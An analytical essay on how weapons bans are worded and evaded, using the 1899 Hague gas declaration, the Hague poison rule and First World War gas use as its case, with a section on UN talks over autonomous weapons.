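# Definitional loopholes in weapons rules: poison gas and autonomous weapons

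## How weapons rules define what they ban

Weapons rules are the treaties and customs that limit which arms states may use in war. They are part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought. IHL also imposes general duties that apply to every weapon: to attack only military targets (distinction), to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain (proportionality) and to take care in planning and carrying out attacks (precautions). A ban on a particular weapon goes further, because those who accept it may not use the weapon at all, however carefully. Drafters of a ban have to describe the weapon, and a government that wants to keep it can look for a version that the description doesn't cover.

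The modern law of war first dealt with definitional loopholes at length in its rules on poison gas. In 1899 a group of states renounced projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas, but by 1915 armies on the Western Front were killing one another with gas. Diplomats in Geneva now face a similar drafting problem with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

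### Loopholes, breaches, reservations and withdrawals

A definitional loophole exists when the wording of a ban fails to cover conduct that its drafters meant to stop. If they left something out on purpose, perhaps because some of them would not have signed otherwise, the omission is a limit of the agreement, and a state that stays within that limit is not cheating. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but both sides knew that it did not cover missiles at sea. Loopholes and limits are hard to tell apart in practice, since a government accused of using a loophole will usually answer that the omission was deliberate.

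A state that breaches a ban does what the words forbid, so it may deny the facts but has no defence in the wording. States also have two lawful ways to escape an obligation, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties, sets a procedure for each. One is a reservation, a statement by which a state, on signing or joining a treaty, excludes or changes the effect of a clause for itself. The state must send the reservation in writing to the others, who can object; twelve months of silence generally count as acceptance. A reservation also reduces the other parties' obligation to the reserving state to the same extent.

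A state can end all its obligations under a treaty by withdrawing, usually through an exit clause. If the treaty has no such clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Some European states have recently left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin (2026) attributed their withdrawal to Russian threats.

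Reservations and withdrawals leave a public, dated record, but a state that uses a loophole can remain a party, maintain that it complies and notify nobody. Other states may learn how it reads the treaty only when the weapon appears on a battlefield. A state can make a reservation only while joining a treaty, so a government that decides years later that it needs the banned weapon has to leave, break the rule or try the easiest option, which is to find a reading that permits the weapon.

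### Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps

People often call any unclear rule "ambiguous", but wording can fail in quite different ways.

An ambiguous term has two distinct meanings. Suppose someone writes in a memo that the staff meeting will be biweekly, and half the office expects two meetings a week while the other half expects one every two weeks. Both meanings are clear, so asking the writer which one they meant settles the question.

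A vague term has one meaning with unclear limits. If a bus company bans large dogs, a Great Dane must stay off and a chihuahua may ride, but the driver has to decide about a beagle. Asking the company may not help, because nobody there has an exact size in mind.

A gap is a case that nobody listed. For example, a school with allergic pupils might forbid peanuts, almonds and walnuts in lunch boxes. The rule is clear, but it allows a parent to pack cashews, which may still put a child in hospital.

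Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps allow different kinds of evasion and need different repairs. An ambiguous term lets a government choose whichever meaning suits it, and the parties can fix this by agreeing on one. A vague term lets a government move along a scale in steps that each barely differ from the last. The usual fix is a number, such as twenty kilograms for the dogs, which removes the doubt but gives an advantage to anyone who can produce a weapon that weighs nineteen. A gap requires no such steps, and it often opens years after the signing, when somebody invents something the drafters could not have listed.

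A phrase can be both vague and ambiguous. "Human control", which many governments want to require of autonomous weapons, is vague because most real systems lie somewhere between a rifle that a soldier aims and fires, which is under human control, and a machine that a soldier switches on and leaves for a month, which is not. The phrase is also ambiguous if some governments mean control over each attack and others mean control over the programming.

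### Five ways to draw a ban

A purpose test defines a banned weapon by what it is for. The standard example is the "sole object" clause of 1899. Drafters like purpose tests because they don't ban the many things that could do harm but exist for other reasons. But purpose depends on people's intentions, and a weapon can have more than one purpose. Under a "sole object" clause, a second purpose, however minor, exempts the weapon. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers closes this loophole by covering lasers specifically designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

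That protocol belongs to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose annexed protocols each deal with one kind of weapon. The protocol's central word, "designed", sets a design test, which depends on what the makers built the weapon to do. This can be checked against blueprints, specifications and test records, so the test is firmer than one based on intentions. Users can get around it by choosing something built for another purpose. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. Armies buy white phosphorus shells mainly to make smoke, so these shells fall outside the definition, although burning phosphorus can burn through flesh to the bone.

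An effect test classifies a weapon by the injury it causes, whatever its makers intended. The CCW's first protocol prohibits weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. A weapon's effects are fully known only after it is used, so a lawyer reviewing a new weapon has to predict them. The word "primary" also leaves room for dispute about which effect matters most. A mine in a plastic case injures its victim with plastic splinters, but its maker can argue that the ban doesn't apply because the blast does most of the damage.

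Even UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, mixes up these tests. It summarises the first protocol twice on one page, once as a rule about weapons "designed to injure" with undetectable fragments and once as a rule about weapons whose "primary effect" is to do so. The treaty uses the second wording. A bomb designed for blast that wounds mostly with plastic splinters would be legal under the design version and illegal under the effect version.

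A capability test defines a weapon by what it can do, regardless of who built it or why. It is the hardest of the five tests to evade, but states tend to resist it because it covers too much. A ban on every aircraft capable of spreading poison, for example, would include crop dusters. Drafters then add exceptions, and evaders exploit those or dispute the measurement. The 1987 missile treaty defined its missiles by "range capability", and the United States accused Russia of testing one, the 9M729, beyond the 500-kilometre threshold. In 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister and gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres, which nobody could verify by looking at the canister. Software capabilities are even harder to verify, because an owner can switch one off for an inspection and restore it with an update.

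The last kind of definition names a means of delivery. Inspectors can apply it easily, but a state can evade it just as easily by delivering the same payload another way. For example, a ban on gas projectiles does not cover gas released from cylinders on the ground.

Most weapons definitions combine several tests, and what they cover depends on whether "and" or "or" joins those tests. The 1899 declaration covered a weapon only if it was a projectile *and* its sole object was to spread gas, so a government could avoid the ban with a weapon that failed either test. If the declaration had used "or", the weapon would have had to fail both.

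### Why a clever reading may still be bad law

A treaty reading that permits a weapon is not necessarily correct. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". Context means the whole text, including its preamble and annexes, and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. States must also consider later agreements about the meaning and later practice that shows such agreement. A state that claims a word has a special meaning must establish that the parties intended it. Under Article 32, negotiating records can confirm the interpretation, or help determine the meaning where Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result.

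The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the text, explained its thinking in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). The Commission regarded interpretation as a single operation that starts from the treaty's text but in which no element outranks the others. It also tied good faith in reading a treaty to the basic duty to perform treaties in good faith, and cited court cases in which governments had tried to do otherwise.

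In one case, Albania had promised its minorities equal treatment, including the right to run their own schools. In 1933 it abolished all private schools, then argued that this was equal treatment because the majority had lost its schools too. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, rejected the argument in 1935. The Commission drew from this line of cases the rule that a state must not evade an obligation "by a merely literal application of the clauses".

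Courts may read a treaty so that it works, but they may not, on that ground, give its provisions a meaning "contrary to their letter and spirit", as the International Court of Justice put it in a passage that the International Law Commission quoted, because that would be revising the treaty. This limit matters at least as much for weapons bans as the principle it restricts. The peace treaties that Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania signed after the Second World War provided for commissions to settle disputes, with a member from each side and a neutral third. The three governments refused to name their members. In 1950 the Court found that they were obliged to, but it would not let the commissions go ahead with two members instead of three.

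Article 31 helps most with ambiguity. The Commission held that when a term has two possible meanings and only one lets the treaty achieve its purpose, good faith requires choosing that one. Article 31 helps less with vagueness, because a rule's purpose can bring a borderline case within it, but honest readers will disagree about how far the purpose extends. It does very little about gaps. Under a school's peanut ban, a parent who sent peanut butter on the theory that the rule covers only whole peanuts would deserve to lose the argument, but a parent who sent cashews would win because they aren't peanuts.

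Few disputes about weapons reach a court. Governments mostly interpret the text themselves and watch how others react, and those reactions carry legal weight. Later practice counts towards a treaty's meaning when it establishes that the parties agree on that meaning. In the Commission's view, not every party has to engage in the practice, but those that don't must have accepted it. A strained reading that nobody contests may eventually become the accepted one.

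### How an observer would recognise norm erosion

A norm is a shared expectation about what states may and may not do, whether or not a treaty states it. A state that never signed a ban may still hold back because it expects outrage. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any matching duty it has under other international law.

Norm erosion is the weakening of such an expectation. Its visible signs are more violations, fewer protests, and excuses that others accept. A single violation doesn't prove erosion. If a government uses a banned weapon in secret, denies it when caught, and is condemned by its friends as well as its enemies, the norm is still fairly strong. Counts of violations can mislead because they also rise when there are more wars or better reporting. A drop in protest is meaningful mainly when it comes from states that used to object to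 the same conduct, especially the violator's allies.

Excuses are the most informative sign of whether a norm is eroding, and the hardest to interpret. A government that denies using gas accepts the whole rule, while one that admits using it but claims the rule does not cover that kind of gas accepts the rule and tries to narrow it. A government that no longer bothers to give an excuse has stopped treating the rule as one. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice took the view that a state confirms a rule when it defends itself by appealing to exceptions within it. That is right, but the effect on the rule also depends on how other governments respond. If they accept the excuse, the rule survives but covers less, and the next government can start from the narrower version. Anyone tracking a norm therefore has to follow the replies as well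 as the excuses, over years. Only the historical record can show whether loopholes cause erosion or merely accompany it.

### The forum for autonomous weapons

Talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) take place under the CCW, which has 128 parties. States choose which of its five protocols to accept. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* showed 117 bound by the protocol on incendiary weapons in March 2025 and 111 by the one on blinding lasers. The other three cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose a new protocol, and the CCW's members discussed autonomous weapons in informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 before creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. In 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they told the Group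 to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether it would be legally binding. Both the Group and its parent body decide by consensus, which allows a single country to block a proposal, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch noted in *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). At the annual meeting of 2024, Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so the delegates met informally. The GGE adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But when that conference met in November, it did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference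 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed to opposition from the United States and Russia. If a new CCW protocol turned out to have a loophole, closing it would also require consensus, so a party using the loophole could block the change.

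## The 1899 ban on gas projectiles, word by word

In August 1898 Russia proposed a conference on limiting armaments, and delegates met at The Hague from May to July 1899. Russia's programme, reprinted in Scott's *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907* (1915), mentioned new firearms, stronger explosives, attacks from balloons, submarines and warships with rams, but not gas. The idea of banning gas shells came up in a committee of naval officers during the conference. The delegates adopted the ban as a separate declaration, alongside two others on balloons and expanding bullets, and states could accept or refuse each one.

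The ban is a single sentence. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in the English text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, commits the parties not to use projectiles whose "sole object" is the "diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The ban covers only weapons that meet every part of that description.

### "Projectiles"

A projectile is something thrown or fired through the air. The word plainly covers artillery shells, which naval officers would have thought of first. It very probably covers bombs from aircraft too, because the conference's Final Act, in the ICRC's version, describes the balloon declaration as a ban on launching "projectiles and explosives" from the air.

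The word "projectiles" leaves out gas that soldiers release without firing anything, whether from cylinders, from burning pots of chemicals or through a pump into a tunnel. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., 2017) notes that people defending wartime decisions later argued that the Hague rules did not cover gas from fixed batteries on the ground.

The conference record gives evidence for reading the ban's restriction to projectiles as either a loophole or a deliberate limit. Russia's delegate also wanted to ban new means of destruction that relied on electricity or chemistry. After a short discussion the delegates left that question to their governments, so they knew they hadn't banned chemical warfare as a whole. But their reasons for banning gas shells had little to do with the shell. Supporters thought such weapons cruel and treacherous and compared them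 with poisoning drinking water, and the same objections apply to gas released from cylinders. Nothing suggests that anyone considered cylinders and chose to allow them. "Loophole" therefore seems the better word, though a government's lawyer could reasonably disagree.

### "Sole object"

The phrase "sole object" had the innocent purpose of exempting ordinary explosive shells. The high explosives of the 1890s gave off poisonous fumes. Picric acid, which filled British lyddite and French melinite shells, produces carbon monoxide when it explodes. A ban on every shell that releases harmful gas would have outlawed much of the world's modern artillery, which no great power would have accepted. The Russian naval delegate, Captain Scheine, explained that the proposal concerned shells meant to spread gas, not those whose explosion happened to produce some.

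The word "sole" exempts lyddite shells, which release gas only as a by-product of exploding, but it may also exempt some shells designed to spread gas. A shell carrying both a large explosive charge and a large dose of gas could be designed to kill with either. The gas is deliberate, so the reason for the exemption doesn't apply. But spreading gas is not the shell's sole object, so on a literal reading the exemption still covers it. The phrase "main object" would have protected lyddite just as well and left a much smaller loophole.

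Miloš Vec, the legal historian who wrote the book's chapter on international law, found that German interpreters often relied on the phrase in this way, arguing that the declaration allowed shells that produced splinters as well as gas. This argument is weak for ordinary gas shells. Every gas shell needs some charge to break it open, and the casing then flies apart, so if those splinters counted as a second object, no gas shell would ever have been illegal. The drafters reasoned that the fumes of an explosive shell are too incidental to count as its object, and the same reasoning applies to the splinters of a gas shell. The argument is stronger for a shell with substantial charges of both gas and explosive, because neither effect is incidental. For such a shell, the literal wording favors the user, and critics have to appeal to the ban's purpose.

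Two jurists whom Vec cites, Karl Strupp and Josef Kunz, went further in the 1920s. They argued that the real purpose of Germany's later chemical shells was to put the enemy out of action, and that spreading gas was only the means. By that reasoning, no weapon could have spreading gas as its sole object, and the ban would forbid nothing. The International Law Commission later held this sort of literalism to be incompatible with good faith.

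When Britain joined the declaration in 1907, its envoy at The Hague, Henry Howard, sent the Dutch foreign minister a note that left out the word "sole", quoting the ban as covering projectiles "the object of which" is to spread gas. The UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) prints that note and an English translation of the declaration with the same omission. The minister's reply, in French, kept the words "pour but unique" ("for sole aim"). The French text is the authentic one, according to the Swedish legal database entry lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, so Britain accepted no wider duty than anyone else. But a British officer who looked up the rule in the official translation would have found a ban noticeably harder to evade than the real one.

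### "Diffusion" of "asphyxiating or deleterious gases"

"Diffusion" is the least troublesome word in the sentence. The French verb, *répandre*, means to spread, and a shell that bursts and releases a cloud of gas plainly does that. A bullet smeared with poison does not, because the poison goes into a wound, but an older rule already covered poisoned weapons.

The word "gases" is easier to exploit. Many chemicals that can poison people through the air are liquids or solids at ordinary temperatures, and a shell scatters them as fine droplets or dust. A strict chemist could say that no gas is involved. The drafters did not define the word, but they probably used it as most people do, for any harmful substance in the air, and a good-faith reader would do the same.

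"Asphyxiating" means suffocating, and "or deleterious" widens the ban to gases that injure in some other way. The declaration sets no threshold for how much harm makes a gas deleterious. The ban clearly covers a gas that kills and not one that merely stinks, but it is unclear whether it covers a gas that makes soldiers weep and cough for twenty minutes. Vec reports that lawyers disagreed over whether the ban covered gases that do not kill, and that the British scholar T. J. Lawrence called the word "deleterious" vague.

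Translation may also affect which gases the ban covers. *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, translates the description of the gases as "asphyxiating poisonous". If "deleterious" means poisonous, the ban probably does not cover a mild irritant, but if it means harmful, the ban may cover a gas that only makes eyes stream. The comparison with poisoned drinking water suggests that the ban's supporters had serious injury in mind, but it does not show that they meant to permit anything milder.

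### Mahan's refusal

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate and the most famous naval writer of the time, voted against the ban. He gave the American delegation three reasons.

Mahan's first objection was that no navy had a working gas shell, so nobody could tell whether it would be decisive, or whether it would cause more injury than was needed to disable an enemy. Second, people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, but every navy now used them, and gas might turn out to be more merciful than the weapons already in service. Third, he thought it illogical to object to choking men with gas when all the delegates accepted the use of torpedoes, which could sink an ironclad at midnight and leave several hundred sailors to drown. These objections reflected a general American reluctance to restrict military inventions, which the delegation also expressed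 in other debates.

The third reason is the most quoted and the least convincing. It shows that lawful ways of dying at sea are terrible, which might be a reason to restrict torpedoes. It also overlooks a difference that matters on land, where gas drifts and can reach people who have nothing to do with the battle. (Lawrence nevertheless made much the same comparison with drowning sailors in 1923, after millions had learned what gas does.)

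Mahan's first reason is harder to dismiss. The declaration's preamble refers to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive bullets because weapons should disable soldiers without uselessly aggravating their suffering. Mahan was asking for evidence that gas shells failed that test, and there was none. Supporters of a ban could fairly reply that governments give up a weapon most easily before their armies depend on it. But acting early also makes a rule harder to draft. None of the delegates had seen the device they were banning, and they described it as a variety of the thing they knew best, a shell.

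Captain William Crozier, another American at the conference, raised the general problem in the debate on bullets. He objected that the proposed ban specified details of construction, such as whether a bullet's hard jacket covered its whole core, so a designer could avoid those details and produce a crueller bullet, for instance one that tumbled end over end in the body. Crozier wanted to forbid bullets that inflicted needlessly cruel wounds, whatever their design. The committee kept the specific wording by twenty votes to two. Governments would have kept arguing about which wounds were needlessly cruel under Crozier's alternative, but his objection applies almost word for word to the gas declaration.

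### Who had accepted the ban, and when it lapsed

According to Scott's dated list of parties, twenty-five signatories ratified the declaration, counting Sweden and Norway separately, and Britain and Nicaragua joined in 1907. Britain had made its agreement depend on a unanimous vote, so the American refusal kept it out for eight years. By 1914 the parties included all the European great powers, the Ottoman Empire, Japan, Belgium, Serbia and Montenegro. None had made a reservation. The United States was the only great power that had not joined.

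The declaration's second sentence limited the duty to wars between parties, which left them free to fire gas shells at anyone else. No African state was on Scott's list, so the rule did not protect most of the people European armies were fighting in 1899.

The next sentence weakened the ban more, because it ended the duty if a state outside the declaration joined either side in a war between parties. Lawyers call such a provision a general participation clause. No government wants to hold back while its enemy's new ally uses gas freely. But the drafters could have met that worry by letting the parties use gas against the newcomer alone, and they instead released all the parties from their promises to one another.

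Mahan's refusal left the United States free to use gas projectiles, and it also meant that the declaration would stop applying to any large war the United States joined. That happened in April 1917. When Germany first released chlorine on the Western Front two years earlier, every state then at war was on Scott's list, so the declaration applied in full. Germany could not have avoided the rule by withdrawing, because a party had to give a year's notice. In 1915, a government that wanted to use gas and still claim to be keeping the rule had to find its excuse in the wording or accuse the other side of breaking the rule first.

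### The older ban on poison

The same conference adopted a convention on land warfare, with a set of rules known as the Hague Regulations. Article 23(a) forbids armies "to employ poison or poisoned arms". A second conference in 1907 kept the rule, changing only "arms" to "weapons" in the English text. The clause came from a draft that governments wrote in Brussels in 1874 but never brought into force, and it reflected a much older custom against poisoning enemies.

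On its face, Article 23(a) closes the gaps in the gas declaration. It doesn't mention "projectiles", so it covers poison released from a cylinder as well as poison fired in a shell. It doesn't contain the words "sole object" either, so adding explosive to a poison shell doesn't take it outside the ban. The note on the gas declaration at lagen.nu supports this reading, since it treats the declaration as one application of the customary bans on poison and on needless suffering. If that is right, the general rule still covers gas that the declaration misses. Article 23 also forbids poison "besides the prohibitions provided by special conventions", which suggests that a special rule adds to the general one and does not replace it.

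But few people read Article 23(a) that way before 1915. Vec found that the textbooks mostly discussed poison in terms of water and food. For Strupp, writing in 1914, it meant contaminating rivers, wells and water pipes. Henry Bonfils, a French professor, listed wells, food and arms, and the French military judge Robert Jacomet listed wells and the spreading of disease. The British manual by Edmonds and Oppenheim repeated the clause without comment. Frantz Despagnet, in 1905, was unusual in comparing the poisoning of air with the poisoning of water. Albrecht Tettenborn, in 1909, also favoured a broad reading of "poison".

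A textbook's silence is weaker evidence than the conduct of governments, because authors tend to discuss the cases they have met. The United States refused the gas declaration but ratified the land-war convention, including its poison clause, as President Roosevelt's 1902 proclamation of the *Convention between the United States of America and Certain Powers* records. Britain ratified that convention in 1900, seven years before it accepted the gas declaration. If either government had thought that "poison" already covered gas shells, staying out of the declaration would have gained it little on land. It could still have had a reason to stay out, since the Regulations governed only land war and Mahan was thinking about ships. But it is more natural to conclude that both governments saw gas and poison as separate subjects. Antoine Pillet, a law professor at the Sorbonne, drew the same line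 as late as 1918, holding that Article 23(a) covered only liquid and solid poisons because the conference had dealt with gas elsewhere. After the war, German writers went further and denied that gas was a poison at all.

That last claim is implausible for a gas that kills by poisoning, and the ordinary meaning of "poison" is not limited to liquids. Pillet's argument is better, but it is hard to reconcile with the opening words of Article 23. Vec also reports the German jurist Michael Bothe's view that the drafters' intentions are of little help with Article 23(a), because nobody at the conference foresaw what gas would become. On balance, the clause probably did forbid lethal gas, however it was delivered. It was less likely to cover gases that only irritate, so it did little to resolve the ambiguity of "deleterious".

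The 1907 version of the convention applied only if every state at war was a party, and Scott shows that Serbia and Montenegro had signed it without ratifying, so it was inapplicable from the start of the war in 1914. Lawyers could still rely on the poison clause in the 1899 version, which both countries had ratified, or on the underlying custom, which has no such requirement. A general who asked in early 1915 whether the law allowed gas clouds should therefore have been told that it probably did not, although most of the standard textbooks did not mention gas under "poison".

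## From tear gas shells to lethal gas, 1914–1918

Historians have found no document showing how the German high command weighed the law before it used gas. The best witness is Fritz Haber, the chemist who ran much of the German gas programme. He explained himself only in October 1923, to a Reichstag committee investigating whether Germany had broken international law. Haber was defending his reputation, so the admissions in *Zur Geschichte des Gaskrieges* (1923), the text of that testimony, are more trustworthy than the excuses.

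The table lists the main steps of the gas war, with the excuse that went with each.

| Date | User | Agent | Delivery | Excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1914 | Germany | Dianisidine salts (sneezing powder) | Shrapnel shell | Not the "sole object"; a dust, so not a "gas" |
| January 1915 | Germany | Xylyl bromide (tear gas) | Explosive shell | Not the "sole object" |
| March 1915, perhaps earlier | France | Ethyl bromoacetate, chloroacetone (tear gases) | Rifle and hand grenades | Too mild to be "deleterious" |
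| April 1915 | Germany | Chlorine | Cylinders | Not "projectiles"; reprisal |
| September 1915 | Britain | Chlorine | Cylinders | Reprisal |
| February 1916 | France | Phosgene | Shells | Reprisal |
| Mid-1916 | Germany | Diphosgene | Shells | Reprisal |
| July 1917 | Germany | Mustard gas | Shells | Not the "sole object" |

### Irritants in grenades and shells

The French army entered the war with 26-millimetre rifle grenades, each holding about 19 cubic centimetres, or a little over a tablespoon, of the tear gas ethyl bromoacetate. Soldiers were meant to shoot them through the firing slits of forts to leave the gun crews inside too distressed to fight. Before the war, the French had tried them on the Bonnot gang, a band of armed robbers, at Choisy-le-Roi.

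Many accounts date the first use in battle to 1914. The Western Front Association's *Professor Fritz Haber* gives that year, and Miloš Vec, in the book by Friedrich and colleagues, specifies August. Haber had the most to gain from an early French date but didn't claim one. He told the committee that the French had few of these grenades in 1914 and that their high command had not asked for them. By his account, France ordered new production in November, using a similar liquid, chloroacetone, because bromine was scarce. General Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, requested the weapons on 7 January 1915, the war ministry issued instructions for them on 21 February, and troops used them in March. A few grenades may well have gone off earlier, but March is the earliest use Haber would call proven. The grenades achieved little, since each held only a tablespoon of liquid, which has no effect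 in an open field.

These grenades contained no explosive charge. As Haber pointed out, they were projectiles whose sole object was to give off vapour, so France could defend them only by claiming that tear gas was not "asphyxiating or deleterious". Major West of the American army's gas service made that argument in the journal *Science* in 1919, on the ground that the grenades did not kill. The French war ministry was more careful in its instructions, telling troops that the vapours were not deadly, at least if they did not inhale too much.

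Haber seized on that qualification. He measured how poisonous a gas was by multiplying its concentration, in milligrams per cubic metre of air, by the number of minutes a cat had to breathe it to suffer fatal harm, so a lower score meant a stronger poison. Ethyl bromoacetate, the French tear gas, scored 3,000 or less, and chlorine, which Germany released at Ypres, scored 7,500. On this scale, the tear gas was more than twice as poisonous as chlorine.

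The comparison is accurate but misleading, as Haber himself explained. Ethyl bromoacetate severely irritates the nose and throat long before a man has breathed a fatal dose, so he runs away. Hydrogen cyanide, which Haber thought about equally deadly dose for dose, causes no such discomfort, and its victims stay and die. But a wounded man or a gun crew behind a blocked exit cannot run from tear gas. The 1899 text supports two readings of "deleterious". The ban covered tear gas if the word describes what a gas can do, but probably didn't if it describes what the gas usually does to soldiers in the field.

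According to Haber, Germany had made no preparations for gas warfare before the war, because its army expected to keep moving and gas is of little use to an army on the move. After the German defeat on the Marne in September 1914, both sides dug in, and Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, had a group of officers and chemists look for a chemical that would drive men out of their trenches.

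Their first product was the Ni shell, which German guns fired at Neuve-Chapelle in northern France on 27 October 1914. The standard German field shell held lead balls packed in explosive powder. It burst into splinters or sprayed the balls forward as shrapnel, depending on how the gunner set the fuse. For the Ni shell, of which factories made several thousand, chemists replaced the powder with dianisidine salts, which formed a fine irritating dust. Carl Duisberg, the industrialist who had first produced the irritant, thought the results quite useful, but the army soon dropped the shell, and 1914-1918-online's *gas warfare* calls the chemical ineffective.

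Haber gave the committee two reasons why the Ni shell was legal. He said it still worked as ordinary shrapnel, so spreading an irritant was not its sole object, and it released a dust, which he compared to snuff, while the declaration covered only gases. The shrapnel argument is good, because the lead balls were the main weapon and the powder was an extra. The dust argument is poor, because the drafters probably used "gases" loosely. A sneezing powder also may not have been "deleterious". The Ni shell would have had a better chance before a neutral court than any other German gas weapon.

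Hans Tappen, a chemist whose brother headed the general staff's operations section, then proposed a 15-centimetre howitzer shell containing liquid xylyl bromide, a tear gas, and 1.5 kilograms of TNT. Falkenhayn watched a test on 9 January 1915. On 31 January German guns fired these T-shells at Russian trenches near Bolimów, west of Warsaw. IBTimes UK's *Poison gas* gives the number fired as almost 20,000, while many histories give 18,000. The attack failed because the liquid did not evaporate in the severe cold and lay harmlessly on the snow. The chemists then added a more volatile substance for winter use, and the army fired the shell again on the Western Front that spring.

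The German defence of the T-shell also relied on the words "sole object". The TNT was more than a token charge, since its splinters could kill, and the gas was meant to drive men out of cover so that ordinary fire could hit them. The declaration's wording does not cover such a shell, though a ban based on the "main object" might have, if tear gas counted as "deleterious".

### Chlorine at Ypres

By mid-December 1914 Falkenhayn had lost patience with irritants and wanted something that would put men out of action permanently. Haber, who had joined the group of chemists, proposed chlorine. German industry had plenty of it, and it is heavier than air, so it sinks into trenches. Haber would have preferred to fire it in shells, but the army was short of ammunition, so he suggested releasing it from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it. The use of cylinders instead of shells, which took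 the attack outside the wording of the declaration, was therefore at least partly due to a munitions shortage.

Special units dug 5,730 cylinders into about six kilometres of the front line north of Ypres in Belgium. They called off seven attempts because of the wind, then opened the valves late in the afternoon of 22 April 1915. Lutz Haber, the chemist's son and a historian of gas warfare, described a cloud that was first white and then yellow-green, rose 10 to 30 metres high and moved at about half a metre per second. The French and Algerian soldiers in its path choked or fled, and the front collapsed.

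Published figures for the chlorine range from 150 to 180 tonnes. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) gives 150, and the arms control specialist Jean Pascal Zanders gives 150 to 168 in a speech reproduced on the page of Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020). The journalist Dave Roos gives 170, and the Czech military history institute (VHU) gives 180 in *Chemical Warfare*. Estimates of the dead vary far more, from about 1,000 to 5,000, and no reliable count exists. The Germans took 60 guns and a good deal of ground, but they had too few reserves nearby to go further because the high command had doubted that the gas would work.

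Haber told the committee that people had greatly exaggerated the effects of the chlorine cloud. He had once walked into one by mistake during a field trial, without a mask, and had recovered within days. He conceded that the gas was deadly close to the cylinders. His experience is weak evidence, since soldiers under fire in a trench often could not leave the cloud as a visitor to a trial could.

Germany defended the gas attack at Ypres by arguing that the declaration covered only projectiles, and that a cylinder is not a projectile. That reading is hard to fault, but it doesn't address the older rule against poison in Article 23(a) of the Hague Regulations, which does not mention projectiles. German officials answered that rule by citing historical precedents. In 1919 the war ministry and the high command described the attack as a modern form of smoking out the enemy. Haber likewise cited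 the sulphur fumes of the Peloponnesian War and the Greek fire of the Middle Ages. But the age of a method doesn't make it lawful. Poisoning wells is older than either, and everyone agreed that Article 23(a) forbade it.

Haber's account of how the army reached its decision is thin. Nobody ever asked him about the law, and he found nothing about it in the war ministry's files from the war's first years. He supposed that Falkenhayn had examined the question personally. He said Falkenhayn accepted that international law set limits and would never have allowed anyone to poison food, wells or weapons. This is second-hand testimony about a man who had died the year before, though it fits the narrow reading of "poison" in the pre-war textbooks. Other evidence counts against Haber's account. Vec notes signs that the plan had to overcome resistance from people who thought it illegal. General Berthold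 von Deimling, who commanded troops at Ypres, later justified the attack by calling war a form of self-defense "that knows no rules".

### The claim of reprisal

German spokesmen also called the gas attack a reprisal, a normally unlawful act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Under today's conditions, as given in the *Belligerent Reprisals Series* from West Point's Lieber Institute, a reprisal must respond to a serious violation, be a last resort, be proportionate and be announced as a reprisal at the time. The conditions were looser in 1915, but even then a reprisal had to respond to something the enemy had already done.

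The dates do not support the German claim. Germany fired irritant shells in October 1914 and January 1915, before the first French use that Haber could prove. It also tried to test chlorine in January, and its gas units reached Ypres in February. The French war ministry issued instructions for the tear gas grenades late that month, and troops used the grenades in March. German preparations for Ypres were therefore well under way before the French use that Germany claimed to be answering. Even if French soldiers did fire a few tear gas grenades in 1914, a tablespoon of irritant that had no effect in the open would not justify releasing 150 tonnes of chlorine.

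Some German officers may nevertheless have believed that France had started gas warfare. In September 1914 the Paris newspaper *Le Matin* reported that French gas shells had killed a whole Prussian company without leaving a wound. The press credited the weapon to the inventor Eugène Turpin. Haber told the committee that such stories had given Germany every reason to expect French gas, but he also said that the French war ministry had tested Turpin's proposals and found them worthless. At best, the stories explain why some Germans mistakenly blamed France. Vec reports that modern historians firmly reject the reprisal claim and hold that Germany wanted the weapon for its own reasons.

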